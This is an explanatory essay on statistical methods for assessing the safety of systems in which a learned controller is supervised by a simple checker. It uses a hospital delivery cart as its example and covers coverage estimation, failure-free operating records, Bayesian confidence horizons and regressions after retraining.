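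The experiment covered a single problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson concluded only that engineers who assume independence may overestimate the reliability of N-version programming, not that the method never works. Some of its supporters criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Hatton partly repeated the experiment with a different task and again found that failures were not independent, but he showed that several versions can be more reliable than one.

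Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently when a critical system's required failure rate is extremely low. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that earlier studies of AI-written code measured whether it was correct and how much it varied, neither of which shows whether programs fail independently.

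### A checker simple enough to be perfect

A doer and a checker have less in common than two programs written for the same task, and the checker can be far simpler. Littlewood and Rushby use this simplicity to avoid the covariance. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much code was free of faults, so the system was required to fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and an engineer might credibly claim that it has no design faults.

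Littlewood and Rushby therefore describe the two channels with different kinds of number. For the complex channel, they use its pfd, *p*. For the simple channel, they use the probability that it is imperfect, *q*. A perfect channel in this sense never fails dangerously, however long it runs. An imperfect one fails on at least one possible demand. The argument has four steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.
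2. A perfect channel never fails, so the system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect.
3. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect channel, namely that it fails every time the complex channel does.
4. Perfection belongs to the design as a whole and doesn't vary from one demand to the next. Learning that the simple channel is imperfect therefore reveals nothing about whether the complex one will fail on this particular demand, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

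The result is

P(system fails) ≤ *p* × *q*

Hard demands no longer invalidate the calculation, because the third step already assumes that an imperfect channel fails on every demand where the complex channel fails.

In practice nobody knows *p* and *q* exactly, and an assessor's doubts about them may be linked. If the complex channel fails in testing, the assessor may wonder whether the designers misunderstood what the whole system has to do, and that would cast doubt on the simple channel too. Littlewood and Rushby collect such shared doubts in a separate term, *C*, the probability of a fault that defeats both channels:

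P(system fails) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p* × *q*

They suggest 0.00001 for *C*, 0.001 for *p* and 0.01 for *q* as plausible and cautious values, which give a bound of about 0.00002, half of it from *C*. If both *p* and *q* were 0.0001, their product would be only 0.00000001, but the bound would still be about 0.00001, because however good the channels are, it cannot fall below *C*, the assessor's doubt about what they share.

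The weakest part of the method is *q*. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that assessors had no experience of estimating it. The evidence would come from formal proof, analysis and failure-free testing. A single dangerous fault found at that stage invalidates the claim, so the designers would have to replace the channel.

Littlewood and Rushby don't discuss removing the simple channel, but their formula covers the case. A missing channel never protects the system, so *q* becomes 1 and the bound rises from *p* × *q* to *p*. With their figures, the probability of failure rises from at most 0.00002 to about 0.001, a factor of 50. The real increase could be larger, because the third step deliberately overstates the pair's risk but doesn't affect the figure for the complex channel alone.

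Aircraft guidelines use similar reasoning. Littlewood and Rushby report that designers can meet the requirements for Level A, the most demanding level, by combining a Level A monitor with a main channel built only to Level C. Removing the monitor would leave a function that requires Level A to a channel built only to Level C.

### Needless actions and the wrong test

The cart resembles another arrangement that Littlewood and Rushby analyse, in which one channel does all the work and a monitor raises the alarm. The bound has the same form, but the main channel's failure rate replaces *p*, and an extra term covers anything the channel and monitor share, such as a sensor. Only the monitor can raise a needless alarm. The probability that it is imperfect in this way is separate from *q*, because a monitor that never misses a danger might still stop the system without cause.

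Littlewood and Rushby weight each kind of failure by the harm it causes and add the results. If a needless alarm could be dangerous, they suggest that the probability of the monitor having a flaw that could cause one may have to be as low as one in a million. Designers can relax that to about one in a thousand if tests show that even a monitor with such a flaw would rarely raise a needless alarm.

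In May 1997, a needless alarm of this kind endangered American Airlines Flight 903. The Airbus A300 had stalled and was rolling faster than 40 degrees per second. The designers had assumed that only faulty data could produce a reading this high, so the monitor reset part of the electronics, and the main instrument displays went blank while the pilots were fighting to recover. The monitor had worked as specified, but a high roll rate was a poor sign of faulty data.

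A checker can also become dependent on the doer when designers try to prevent false alarms. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks still held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the system had selected the one it rated healthier, but that computer could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level and could have warned the crew, but the aircraft suppressed its low-fuel warning unless both pump computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to prevent false warnings, since the pump computers had better data.

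Both cases limit how much the bound can help the hospital. The few lines of logic in the cart's checker may well be perfect at braking whenever the sensor reads less than 1.3 metres. But that reading is only a sign that a person is in the way, and a poor one when the person is lying on the floor. Littlewood and Rushby say that the quality of such a sign varies from one demand to another, so engineers have to assess its reliability rather than whether it is perfect. The hospital already knows that its checker misses some people, so *q* is 1, and the bound is no lower than it would be without the checker.

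### Coverage belongs to the pair

Many engineers who distrust N-version programming still trust checkers, because a checker does quite a different job from the doer and should therefore make different mistakes. Popov and Strigini (2010) agree that this difference is worth having, but they use a mathematical model in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* to show that it does not make the pair any easier to assess.

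Popov and Strigini give the example of a program that calculates the sine of a positive number *x*. A simple checker rejects any answer greater than 1 or clearly greater than *x*, because a correct sine never is. When *x* is 1, the right answer is about 0.84, so the checker rejects 1.2 but accepts 0.3. Its coverage would be close to 100 per cent for a program whose wrong answers are always far too high, and zero for one whose wrong answers are always too low. They conclude that coverage describes a checker together with a particular doer, and that measuring a checker in isolation is "suspect or meaningless".

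They also warn against the natural approach of measuring coverage separately for each class of demand and weighting the results by how common each class is. For the cart, this gives 0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.7, or 99.6 per cent. The correct weights are the shares of the doer's failures in each class, 9 per cent easy and 91 per cent hard, which give 73 per cent. In another system the same method could underestimate coverage, so the estimate doesn't provide a safe limit.

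Engineers often measure coverage by fault injection, deliberately putting faults into the doer and counting how many the checker catches. Popov and Strigini accept this method for faults caused by cosmic rays, because a stronger beam with the same mix of radiation produces the same kinds of fault, only more often. There is no such assurance for software faults, since the faults an engineer thinks of injecting may have nothing in common with those the developers left behind. In principle, the coverage in a new setting could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Popov and Strigini consider the extremes unlikely, but say that engineers who apply a figure to a new setting need an argument for how large the error might be, and that published studies usually don't include one.

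A better doer can even make the pair worse. Suppose an older version of the cart's doer failed on 0.0002 of easy trips and 0.001 of hard ones, and the first table describes the current version.

| | Older doer | Current doer |
|---|---|---|
| Mishap probability per trip, doer alone | 0.00021 | 0.00011 |
| Coverage of the same checker | 98.5% | 73% |
| Mishap probability per trip, with checker | 0.0000032 | 0.00003 |

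The current doer alone is nearly twice as safe as the older one, but when the checker is added, the cart is nine times more dangerous with the current doer than with the older one, because the current doer fails mostly where the checker is weak. A hospital should prefer the older doer if it plans to keep the checker, and the current doer if it is about to remove the checker.

### A monitor watching a learned driver

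Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in a simulated car. They wanted to test whether a monitor's coverage stays the same whatever it watches. If it did, a manufacturer could measure coverage once, then estimate the safety of each new version of the driving software by multiplying that version's failure rate by the share of failures the monitor misses.

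A neural network drove the car, and a separate monitor triggered emergency braking when it detected an imminent collision. The monitor used LiDAR, while the network relied on other sensors. The researchers saved the network at several stages of its training and tested each version on the same set of trips. They let the network drive without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed the recorded trips that had ended in a crash, but let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the collision. A needless stop earlier in the trip could have changed what followed, so that the car never met the hazard.

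Terrosi and colleagues found that training the network further could make the monitor less effective. Training could even make the whole car less safe while making the network itself safer. As a network improves, the dangerous situations that remain may increasingly be ones the monitor cannot handle.

The study shows that this can happen, but not how often it does in real vehicles. It used networks whose training was stopped early, so they still crashed easily. It also set up the replays so that the monitor's needless alarms could do no harm. Even so, the result means that a manufacturer cannot assume that coverage measured with one version still holds after retraining.

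### Using a coverage figure from another product

When a hospital buys a checker, any coverage figure in the supplier's brochure describes how the checker performed with the doer, faults and surroundings in the supplier's tests. If the supplier's doer failed evenly across all trips, the checker in the first table would have a coverage of 99.6 per cent, but with the hospital's doer its coverage is 73 per cent. A hospital that relied on the supplier's figure would expect less than one collision in every two million trips, but would have about 60 in that many trips.

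When the hospital is deciding whether to remove the checker, the dangerous error is the opposite one, underestimating the checker's coverage. Suppose the supplier measured 73 per cent, but the hospital's doer fails evenly across all trips, so the real coverage is 99.6 per cent. A long record shows 0.44 collisions per million supervised trips. Using the supplier's figure, the hospital divides this by 0.27 and expects about 1.6 collisions per million trips from the doer alone. The actual number would be 110. A low estimate of coverage is cautious while the checker is in place, but it makes removal look much safer than it is. In this case the hospital could find the mistake in its own records, which would contain about 109 justified stops per million trips.

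Even an identical cart in another hospital isn't a safe source for a coverage figure. If only one trip in 10,000 were hard there, instead of one in 100, the same checker with the same doer would have 97 per cent coverage. A borrowed figure is more credible if the doer and the mix of trips are the same, or if it concerns random hardware faults, which depend less on how the developers wrote the software. Otherwise, it can help an engineer decide what to test, but the hospital has to measure coverage with its own doer in its own corridors. Similarly, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed methods for reducing road tests of assisted and automated driving and found none that could fully replace them.

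## How much trouble-free operation is enough

The hospital has to count justified interventions with its own doer in its own corridors, and know when it has counted for long enough. A week without trouble proves little, because even a bad cart can easily get through a week by chance. A simple formula gives the strongest claim that a trouble-free record can support by itself. A more elaborate method also uses what engineers knew about the cart before its first trip.

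### The 3/*n* bound

Suppose an event happens on a fraction *r* of trips, independently from one trip to the next. The chance of *n* trips without the event is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. If *r* is large, a long clean record would be a fluke. To find the largest *r* that the record leaves plausible, the hospital sets this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *r*, the left side is close to e⁻ʳⁿ, so *rn* is about 3. After *n* clean trips, the hospital can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*. After a hundred thousand clean trips, that limit is about one in 33,000. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

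What the bound proves depends on which event the hospital counts.

| Event that never happened in a million trips | What is below about 3 per million, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| A mishap with the checker on | The risk of the doer and checker together, *p*(1 − *c*) |
| A justified intervention | The risk that removing the checker adds, *pc* |
| Either of them | The risk of the doer alone, *p* |

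The decision to remove the checker depends on the last two rows. They hold only if the hospital recognises every justified intervention and the checker doesn't also prevent collisions in unlogged ways, such as by slowing the cart.

If the event does happen, the 3 rises to 4.7 after one event, 7.8 after three and 17 after ten. The earlier example had 7 stops that clearly prevented a collision and 30 close cases in a million trips. The added risk is below about 13 per million trips if only the 7 count, and below about 49 if all 37 do. Sorting the close cases better would narrow that range much more than a few more months of trips would.

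The bound also shows how long the hospital has to wait. Suppose its 20 carts each make 50 trips a day, for a total of 1,000. Showing that the doer fails less than once in a million trips takes 3 million trips without a failure, or about eight years. Showing that it fails less than once in 10 million takes 82 years. A doer that only just meets the target has a 5 per cent chance of completing the required trips without a failure, and one that is ten times better than the target still has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once.

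### Hundreds of millions of miles

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same formula to self-driving cars. American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95 per cent confidence that their fatality rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

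That is the most favourable case, because it assumes no deaths. If the cars kill people at about the same rate as human drivers, estimating that rate to within 20 per cent takes about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and ordinary crashes are far more common, so a few million miles can be enough for them.

Derek Jones criticized the choice of 100 cars in a mailing-list discussion quoted by Chambers (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, and called the 400-year figure "just silly". Lorenzo Strigini, one of the researchers behind the confidence horizon, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation at all. A fleet of 100,000 cars assumes that mass operation has already been allowed. Strigini wrote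 that regulators can see afterwards that most types of airliner had low accident rates, but at certification they have to judge whether a new type will be one of the few that kill many passengers.

Waymo's cars had driven roughly 100 million miles with passengers and no driver by December 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025). The article discusses Jonathan Slotkin's argument that the results, with far fewer injuries and airbag deployments than among human drivers, resemble those of a clinical trial stopped early because the treatment works. There is much less evidence about deaths. Even if nobody had died in those 100 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be 3 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

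Justified interventions give the hospital a similar shortcut, since with 99 per cent coverage there are 99 of them for every mishap.

### Proven in use

Some engineering standards accept long use as evidence that a component is safe, which they call "proven in use". An annex to IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, gives guidance on this. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* gives an example in which the guidance requires nearly 500,000 hours without a failure for 99 per cent confidence in software that should run for 100,000 hours without one. That figure comes from the same formula, with 4.6 in place of 3. One failure in 100,000 hours is also the standard's weakest target for critical hardware. The hospital's 20 carts, each running ten hours a day, would need between six and seven years to accumulate the nearly 500,000 hours.

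The chapter calls the guidance "all but inapplicable in most cases for software", because the hours count only under strict conditions:

- The software has to stay exactly the same throughout, with no updates.
- The surroundings and the mix of inputs have to match the intended future use.
- Somebody has to notice every failure, since a single one invalidates the result.

An assessor can't allow for slightly different operating conditions by lowering confidence only slightly. Software follows discrete branches, so a small change in how people use it can produce a large change in what it does.

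To meet the last condition for the doer, the hospital would have to count every justified intervention as a failure. ISO 26262, the standard for faults in road vehicles' electrical and electronic systems, also allows proven-in-use arguments, and statistical claims made under it have the same difficulties.

A related standard, ISO 21448, covers equipment that works as built but is still not good enough for the situation. Betschinske and colleagues analyse its example of an automatic emergency brake, a kind of checker that can cause a rear-end collision by braking needlessly. The example requires needless braking to be no more likely than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. Engineers work out the average distance between those collisions from traffic statistics, apply a safety factor, and calculate how far they have to drive in testing. The hospital could set a limit on its own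 checker's needless stops in the same way.

For cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over, a draft technical specification suggests about as much road testing as for today's driver assistance. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the test distance would be too long to drive if engineers derived it the same way as for driver assistance.

### Using what engineers already know

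The 3/*n* bound doesn't include anything known about the cart before its first trip, even though its developers have tested it and may have proved some things about it. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge. It starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in.

Nobody can justify a complete prior. An engineer might be 90 per cent sure that the failure rate is below some figure, but have no idea how to divide the other 10 per cent among the higher rates. A mathematically convenient curve would add assumptions that the engineer can't defend, and with few or no failures in the record, the answer depends heavily on those assumptions. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only the part of the prior that the engineer can defend, and fills in the rest with whatever distribution leads to the most pessimistic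 conclusion.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied this method to Kalra and Paddock's question in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* and arrived at 69 million fatality-free miles instead of 275 million. They assumed that before any road testing, an assessor is 90 per cent confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than the average human driver.

The worst case assigns the remaining 10 per cent probability to a car only just more dangerous than a human driver, because that unacceptable car would take longest to detect. The odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of the safe car, and 95 per cent confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so the evidence has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. The safe car would drive 69 million miles without a death about 99 per cent of the time and the dangerous one about 47 per cent of the time, which gives the required ratio of 2.1.

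If the assessor starts with only 10 per cent confidence in the safer car, the odds have to rise by a factor of 171, from 1:9 to 19:1. That takes 476 million miles, far more than Kalra and Paddock's figure. Their 95 per cent confidence means that a car worse than the target would have at most a 5 per cent chance of producing such a clean record, whereas the 95 per cent in the Bayesian calculation is the probability that the car meets the target, given the prior and the record.

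So the saving of about 200 million miles comes from the prior, which somebody has to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior could rest on a learned driving system "backed up by non-ML safety channels" that are simple enough to verify and that act as checkers.

### The confidence horizon

The confidence horizon is the amount of future operation that a clean record supports at an acceptable risk of a mishap. Bishop and colleagues calculate it as follows:

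1. An assessor states a probability *P* that the pfd is zero, meaning that the design contains no fault that could ever cause a mishap. Physical breakdowns and other people's recklessness don't count.
2. With probability 1 − *P*, the design does contain such a fault, and causes a mishap on an unknown fraction *r* of demands. The assessor doesn't have to say which values of *r* are likely.
3. The system completes *T* demands without a mishap. A faulty system would have managed this with probability *s* = (1 − *r*)ᵀ.
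4. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system will complete a further *kT* demands without a mishap:

(*P* + (1 − *P*)*s*ᵏ⁺¹) / (*P* + (1 − *P*)*s*)

5. The assessor takes the value of *r* that makes this probability lowest, and uses the result as the confidence. The horizon is *kT* for the largest *k* at which the confidence is still high enough.

The worst case is a failure rate between that of a very dangerous system and that of a nearly perfect one. A very dangerous system would already have caused a mishap, and a nearly perfect one would probably not cause one in the future. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, describe this worst case as one in which all the doubt falls on a single failure rate.

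Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that the supervised cart has no such fault, and the cart then makes 100,000 trips without a collision. For the next 500,000 trips (*k* = 5), the worst case is a cart that hits somebody about once in 270,000 trips.

| | Cart without a fault | Cart that fails once in 270,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the first trip | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of 100,000 trips without a collision | 100% | 69% |
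| Probability after those trips | 92.9% | 7.1% |
| Chance of another 500,000 without a collision | 100% | 16% |

The chance of another 500,000 trips without a collision is therefore 0.929 + 0.071 × 0.16, or about 94 per cent. The 3/*n* bound is far less encouraging, because after 100,000 clean trips it still allows three collisions per 100,000, or 15 in the next 500,000.

Most of the assessor's confidence comes from the prior here too. The assessor would have been at least 90 per cent confident about those 500,000 trips before the cart had moved, so the record added four percentage points. Bishop and colleagues calculated the prior needed for 95 per cent confidence over different horizons. The last column applies their figures to the cart.

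| Prior probability that the pfd is zero | Horizon as a multiple of past operation | Horizon after 100,000 clean trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 10 million trips |
| 0.92 | 5 | 500,000 trips |
| 0.82 | 1 | 100,000 trips |
| 0.50 | 0.2 | 20,000 trips |
| 0.07 | 0.04 | 4,000 trips |

For a horizon 100 times as long as the operating record, the assessor needs to be almost as confident before seeing the record as after. For a short horizon, modest prior confidence is enough, and the system can gather more evidence while it runs. Rushby and colleagues suggest that aviation already works like this. A new aircraft type might make only about 1,000 test flights before certification, far too few to support confidence in the hundreds of millions of flights that a successful type may make. But they may be enough to support the first six months with a small fleet, and that experience then supports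 a longer period with more aircraft.

### A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster

If the number of carts stays the same, the horizon converts directly from trips into time, so with *k* = 5, a year without a collision supports the next five years of operation. If the hospital keeps adding carts, the fleet will make that number of trips in less than five years.

Suppose a hospital group adds carts at a constant rate. The size of the fleet is proportional to the time elapsed, *t*, so the total number of trips is proportional to *t*². By the end of the horizon, *h* years later, the total has to be *k* + 1 times what it was:

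(*t* + *h*)² = (*k* + 1)*t*²

*h* = (√(*k* + 1) − 1)*t*

For *k* = 5, this gives 1.45*t*, so a year without a collision supports about the next 17 months. The result is the same whether the group adds two carts a month or 20, as long as the rate stays constant.

A sudden increase in the rate shortens the horizon. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, a manufacturer that has delivered vehicles at a constant rate for five years has a horizon of 7.2 years. If it doubles production, the horizon drops to 5.8 years. The effect is much greater at the end of a small trial. In another example, five vehicles run for two years without a mishap, which gives a horizon of ten years if no more are added. If the manufacturer starts adding ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below about 15 months. In both cases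 the horizon grows again as long as there are no mishaps, so the operator can use it to decide how fast to expand.

### What one mishap does

A single collision caused by the design shows that the pfd is not zero, so the probability *P* drops to zero and the method no longer supports any future operation.

Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable in the early months. If a vehicle should have fewer than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 is a strong warning. Later it becomes too strict, because even a system that meets its target will eventually have a mishap. If the target is one mishap in a million trips, a cart that exactly meets it has about a 10 per cent chance of a mishap in its first 100,000 trips and a 50 per cent chance in its first 700,000. After a mishap, the method can't distinguish an acceptable but unlucky cart from a bad one.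 After many mishaps, ordinary statistics can measure the rate, but Bishop and colleagues acknowledge having no answer for the period in between.

Zhao and colleagues' method can still be used after a death, because their prior rules out a death rate of zero. By their formula, however, an assessor who needed 69 million miles without a death would need about 1.6 billion in total if one death occurred. The total rises this much because the pessimistic assumption changes. To make the death count as heavily as possible against the car being safe, the method now assumes that a safe car would kill somebody only once in 10¹⁵ miles.

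A justified intervention counts as a mishap when assessing the doer alone. Suppose that on its second day, the cart's doer steers toward a patient and the checker stops it in time. The pair still has a clean record and keeps its horizon. But the claim that the doer has a pfd of zero is false, so the hospital can't use it to justify removing the checker.

### The doer needs a prior of its own

Few people would say they were 90 per cent sure that a learned controller contains no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues think it implausible that the control functions of automated vehicles in general have any substantial probability of a zero pfd, because these functions are complex and depend heavily on machine learning. They find it plausible for vehicles that do simple tasks in controlled places, because such vehicles can have a safety monitor simple enough to verify thoroughly. Their example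 is a LiDAR-based monitor that brakes if the vehicle approaches a fixed obstacle too fast, which is almost exactly what the cart's checker does.

Removing the checker therefore removes the hospital's reason for the high prior. If the doer's own prior is 0.5 instead of 0.92, 100,000 trips support confidence in the next 20,000 instead of the next 500,000. At 1,000 trips a day, that is 20 days instead of 500. With a prior of 0.07, it is four days. Even these figures assume that the doer needed no justified intervention during the 100,000 trips.

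In a busy hospital, the prior may be weak even with the checker in place. Strigini (2021) notes that a monitor is less likely to be perfect in a more complex environment, partly because its designers must limit false alarms. The cart's checker, for example, misses some people on the floor.

Engineers can make the weaker claim that the doer's pfd is below some very small figure. Bishop and colleagues illustrate this with a car whose developers are 80 per cent confident that it has no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres. If they accept a 10 per cent chance of a mishap during testing, *k* is about 3. One car can drive for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. If there are no accidents, the cars have then driven for 13 vehicle-months, which gives the developers enough confidence for another 39, or 4.3 months with nine cars.

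This works only while the claimed failure rate implies little risk over the planned operation. At one accident in 100 million kilometres, a million kilometres of testing adds a 1 per cent risk of an accident, which the developers can ignore. But if the developers of a cart claim only that it fails on no more than one trip in 1,000, the method will never predict a lower rate, even after a billion trips without a failure. To improve the prediction, they need other evidence for a stronger claim, such as simulation or proofs of certain software properties.

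They also have to justify the 80 per cent. Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that passed a given set of checks would ever fail because of the flaws those checks are meant to find. Zhao and colleagues would start from the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that proved fault-free. A hospital with one of the first learned carts has no such history. Confidence in a careful process can also be badly wrong. Bishop and colleagues point out that the early Space Shuttle software had a one-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

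### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, who with Wagner proposed deploying with feedback from the field, rejects this way of building confidence. In *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), he argues that using a clean start as proof that further testing is safe exposes people on public roads to undue risk. He raises the same objection to arguments that a system is "probably perfect" and to releasing updates in phases.

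Later work by the method's authors supports part of this. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, a short paper from 2024, examine the risk at the start of operation. They suppose that an assessor is 99 per cent sure that a new system fails no more than once in a billion demands, and that if this is wrong, it fails at most once in 1,000. The upper bound on the risk of the next demand is then

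0.99 × 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

This bound is 10,000 times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 per cent chance that the claim is wrong. Tightening the claim from one in a billion to one in a trillion would therefore make almost no difference. Accident-free operation reduces the bound slowly. An assessor who is 80 per cent confident in a rate of one in 100,000 needs to see about 1,000 demands without an accident before believing even one in 10,000. The people around the system bear the risk during those demands.

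In messages from December 2025 that Chambers quotes, Strigini also agrees with Koopman that the assumption of an unchanging system in unchanging use is "normally wrong". He still thinks the calculation is useful, because a claim that fails even under ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic, and because people continue to claim great safety on seriously inadequate evidence. He adds that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on how much confidence there was beforehand. Chambers goes further than Koopman and calls claims based on operating experience "toxic groupthink", arguing that any change to the code or to a neural network's parameters invalidates them.

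These replies support using the method to reject weak claims better than they support using it to justify expansion. A 94 per cent confidence of no collision leaves a 6 per cent chance of at least one, and neither the formula nor the clean record can show that patients and visitors should accept that risk.

A temporary checker partly answers Koopman's objection, because it limits the harm while the hospital gathers evidence about the doer. Once the hospital removes the checker, the objection applies in full, so the hospital should gather as much of its evidence as possible before then.

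Koopman instead bases confidence on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Koopman and Wagner proposed a positive trust balance, which combines testing with engineering rigour, feedback from operation and an open safety culture. For the cart, the safety case might claim that the doer sees people on the floor, that it slows at blind corners, and that its developers have identified every kind of obstacle in the building. The hospital would check each claim separately. If the checker stopped the cart for a trailing oxygen hose missing from the safety case, the hospital would have to revise the argument before expanding, even though nobody was hurt and the count of clean trips was still rising.

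The two approaches can work together. Bishop and colleagues describe their calculation as one way to put numbers on a safety case that operators update from experience, and they cite Koopman's work as part of the same pattern. In Bishop and colleagues' method, enough trips without a mishap can permit the next step, provided the prior was sound. But a safety case also requires an explanation of why the trips were safe, which is harder to produce for a learned doer than for a distance sensor.

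In *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, Koopman (2025) questions the usual definition of a safety case because it refers to "a given operating environment", while automated vehicles work in environments that change and that nobody has completely defined.

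## When the doer, the checker or the surroundings change

A count of trouble-free trips predicts future trips only if the same system continues to operate in the same way under the same conditions. Statisticians usually treat the trips as independent and identically distributed, meaning one trip's outcome doesn't affect another's and every trip has the same chance of failure.

The cart's trips are not quite independent, since a freshly washed floor can affect a whole morning of them, but Bishop and colleagues consider independence an acceptable approximation when mishaps are rare. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derive bounds for failure-free records that allow for an assessor's doubts about independence. The requirement that future trips resemble past ones is a bigger worry and harder to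 relax, because an update, a worn brake, a new ward or the removal of the checker can each make them differ.

### Updating the doer

Developers update learned controllers often. Bishop and colleagues say that, for consumer cars at the present pace of development, a prediction based on past operation holds only for the short periods between upgrades.

An update can also break something that used to work, which software engineers call a regression. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, measured this in the TIGARS project. Their neural network classified sessions on a computer network as clean or as attacks. They trained it on 40 per cent of a set of about a million sessions and tested it on 170,603 others. They then retrained it with another 40 per cent of the set added and repeated the test. Accuracy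 rose from 97.7 to 99 per cent, but the retrained network misclassified 784 sessions it had previously got right.

The rounded percentages imply that the network made about 3,900 errors before retraining and 1,700 afterwards. Retraining corrected about 3,000 errors and introduced 784, so nearly half of the remaining errors were new. The experiment is several years old and did not involve driving, so its figures are weak evidence of how often a current controller would regress. It does show that a better average can hide new failures. Bloomfield and colleagues also found regressions in groups of networks working together, and knew of no theory showing that the benefits of retraining always outweigh them.

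Suppose the cart has made 100,000 trips without a justified intervention, and its developers then retrain the doer. The new version has a higher average score and no longer mistakes hanging sheets for walls, but it sometimes overlooks a walking frame. The 100,000 trips could not have revealed this fault because the cart made them with the old version.

The hospital could replay recorded trips through the new version to look for regressions, provided the replay is repeatable. The TIGARS team's simulator for an automated golf cart processed only about 57 seconds of driving per minute, and its timing varied between runs, so a repeated test could give different results for reasons unrelated to the update. Running the old version several times first would show how much the results vary without the update.

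When the checker intervenes with good reason, the developers will want to repair the fault it revealed, but the repair produces a new doer with no track record. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to machine-learning systems cannot be relied on to reduce the probability of failure, and might only make it go up and down.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide templates for safety arguments that treat such changes separately from the original design. The developers must argue that the agreed changes are adequate, that they have implemented and deployed them correctly, and that they have suitable infrastructure for making changes. The templates also distinguish reasons to believe a claim is false from reasons to doubt it. An update usually gives the hospital a reason to doubt a claim, and new evidence may resolve that doubt.

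### When the checker's coverage drifts

Wear can make the checker less effective even when its logic stays the same. The cart's checker allows 0.75 metres for braking and 0.25 metres for error. If the brake loses a quarter of its force, stopping from full speed takes the whole metre. If it loses a third, the cart can hit a stationary person at half a metre per second. The log would still show the checker acting at the right distance, and only a record of where the cart stopped would reveal the problem.

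Coverage can also fall even when nobody has changed the checker and no part has worn out. Terrosi and colleagues showed in simulations that further training of the doer can leave failures that its monitor handles badly. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a camera network may compensate for certain LiDAR failures and then stop doing so after retraining. The hospital cart would have this problem if a retrained doer no longer noticed people on the floor, whom the checker's waist-high beam can miss.

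Falling coverage is especially misleading when the hospital is considering removing the checker. Suppose the doer still fails dangerously ten times per million trips, but the checker's coverage drops from 99 to 50 per cent.

| Per million trips | Coverage of 99% | Coverage of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Justified interventions | 9.9 | 5 |
| Mishaps | 0.1 | 5 |
| Dangerous failures of the doer | 10 | 10 |

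The number of justified interventions halves, so the doer appears to have improved. The hospital would eventually learn otherwise from the extra mishaps, but at 1,000 trips a day it has about a 40 per cent chance of seeing none in six months. In that time it would expect about one justified intervention instead of two, a difference too small to notice.

The hospital therefore needs to test the checker directly. It could regularly drive the cart towards a soft target at full speed, record when the brake engages and where the cart stops, and repeat the test with targets at different heights. These tests would detect a dirty sensor or a worn brake, but they would not measure coverage, which also depends on how the doer fails.

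### New places, seasons and habits

The chance of failure depends on the mix of trips as well as on the equipment. If a fraction *tᵢ* of trips is of type *i*, and the doer fails on a fraction *qᵢ* of those, then

*p* = *t*₁*q*₁ + *t*₂*q*₂ + …

In the earlier example, 1 per cent of trips were hard and the doer failed on about one trip in 9,100. If the hospital sends the same cart to a physiotherapy ward where somebody is on the floor during 5 per cent of trips, the doer's failure rate rises to about one trip in 2,000.

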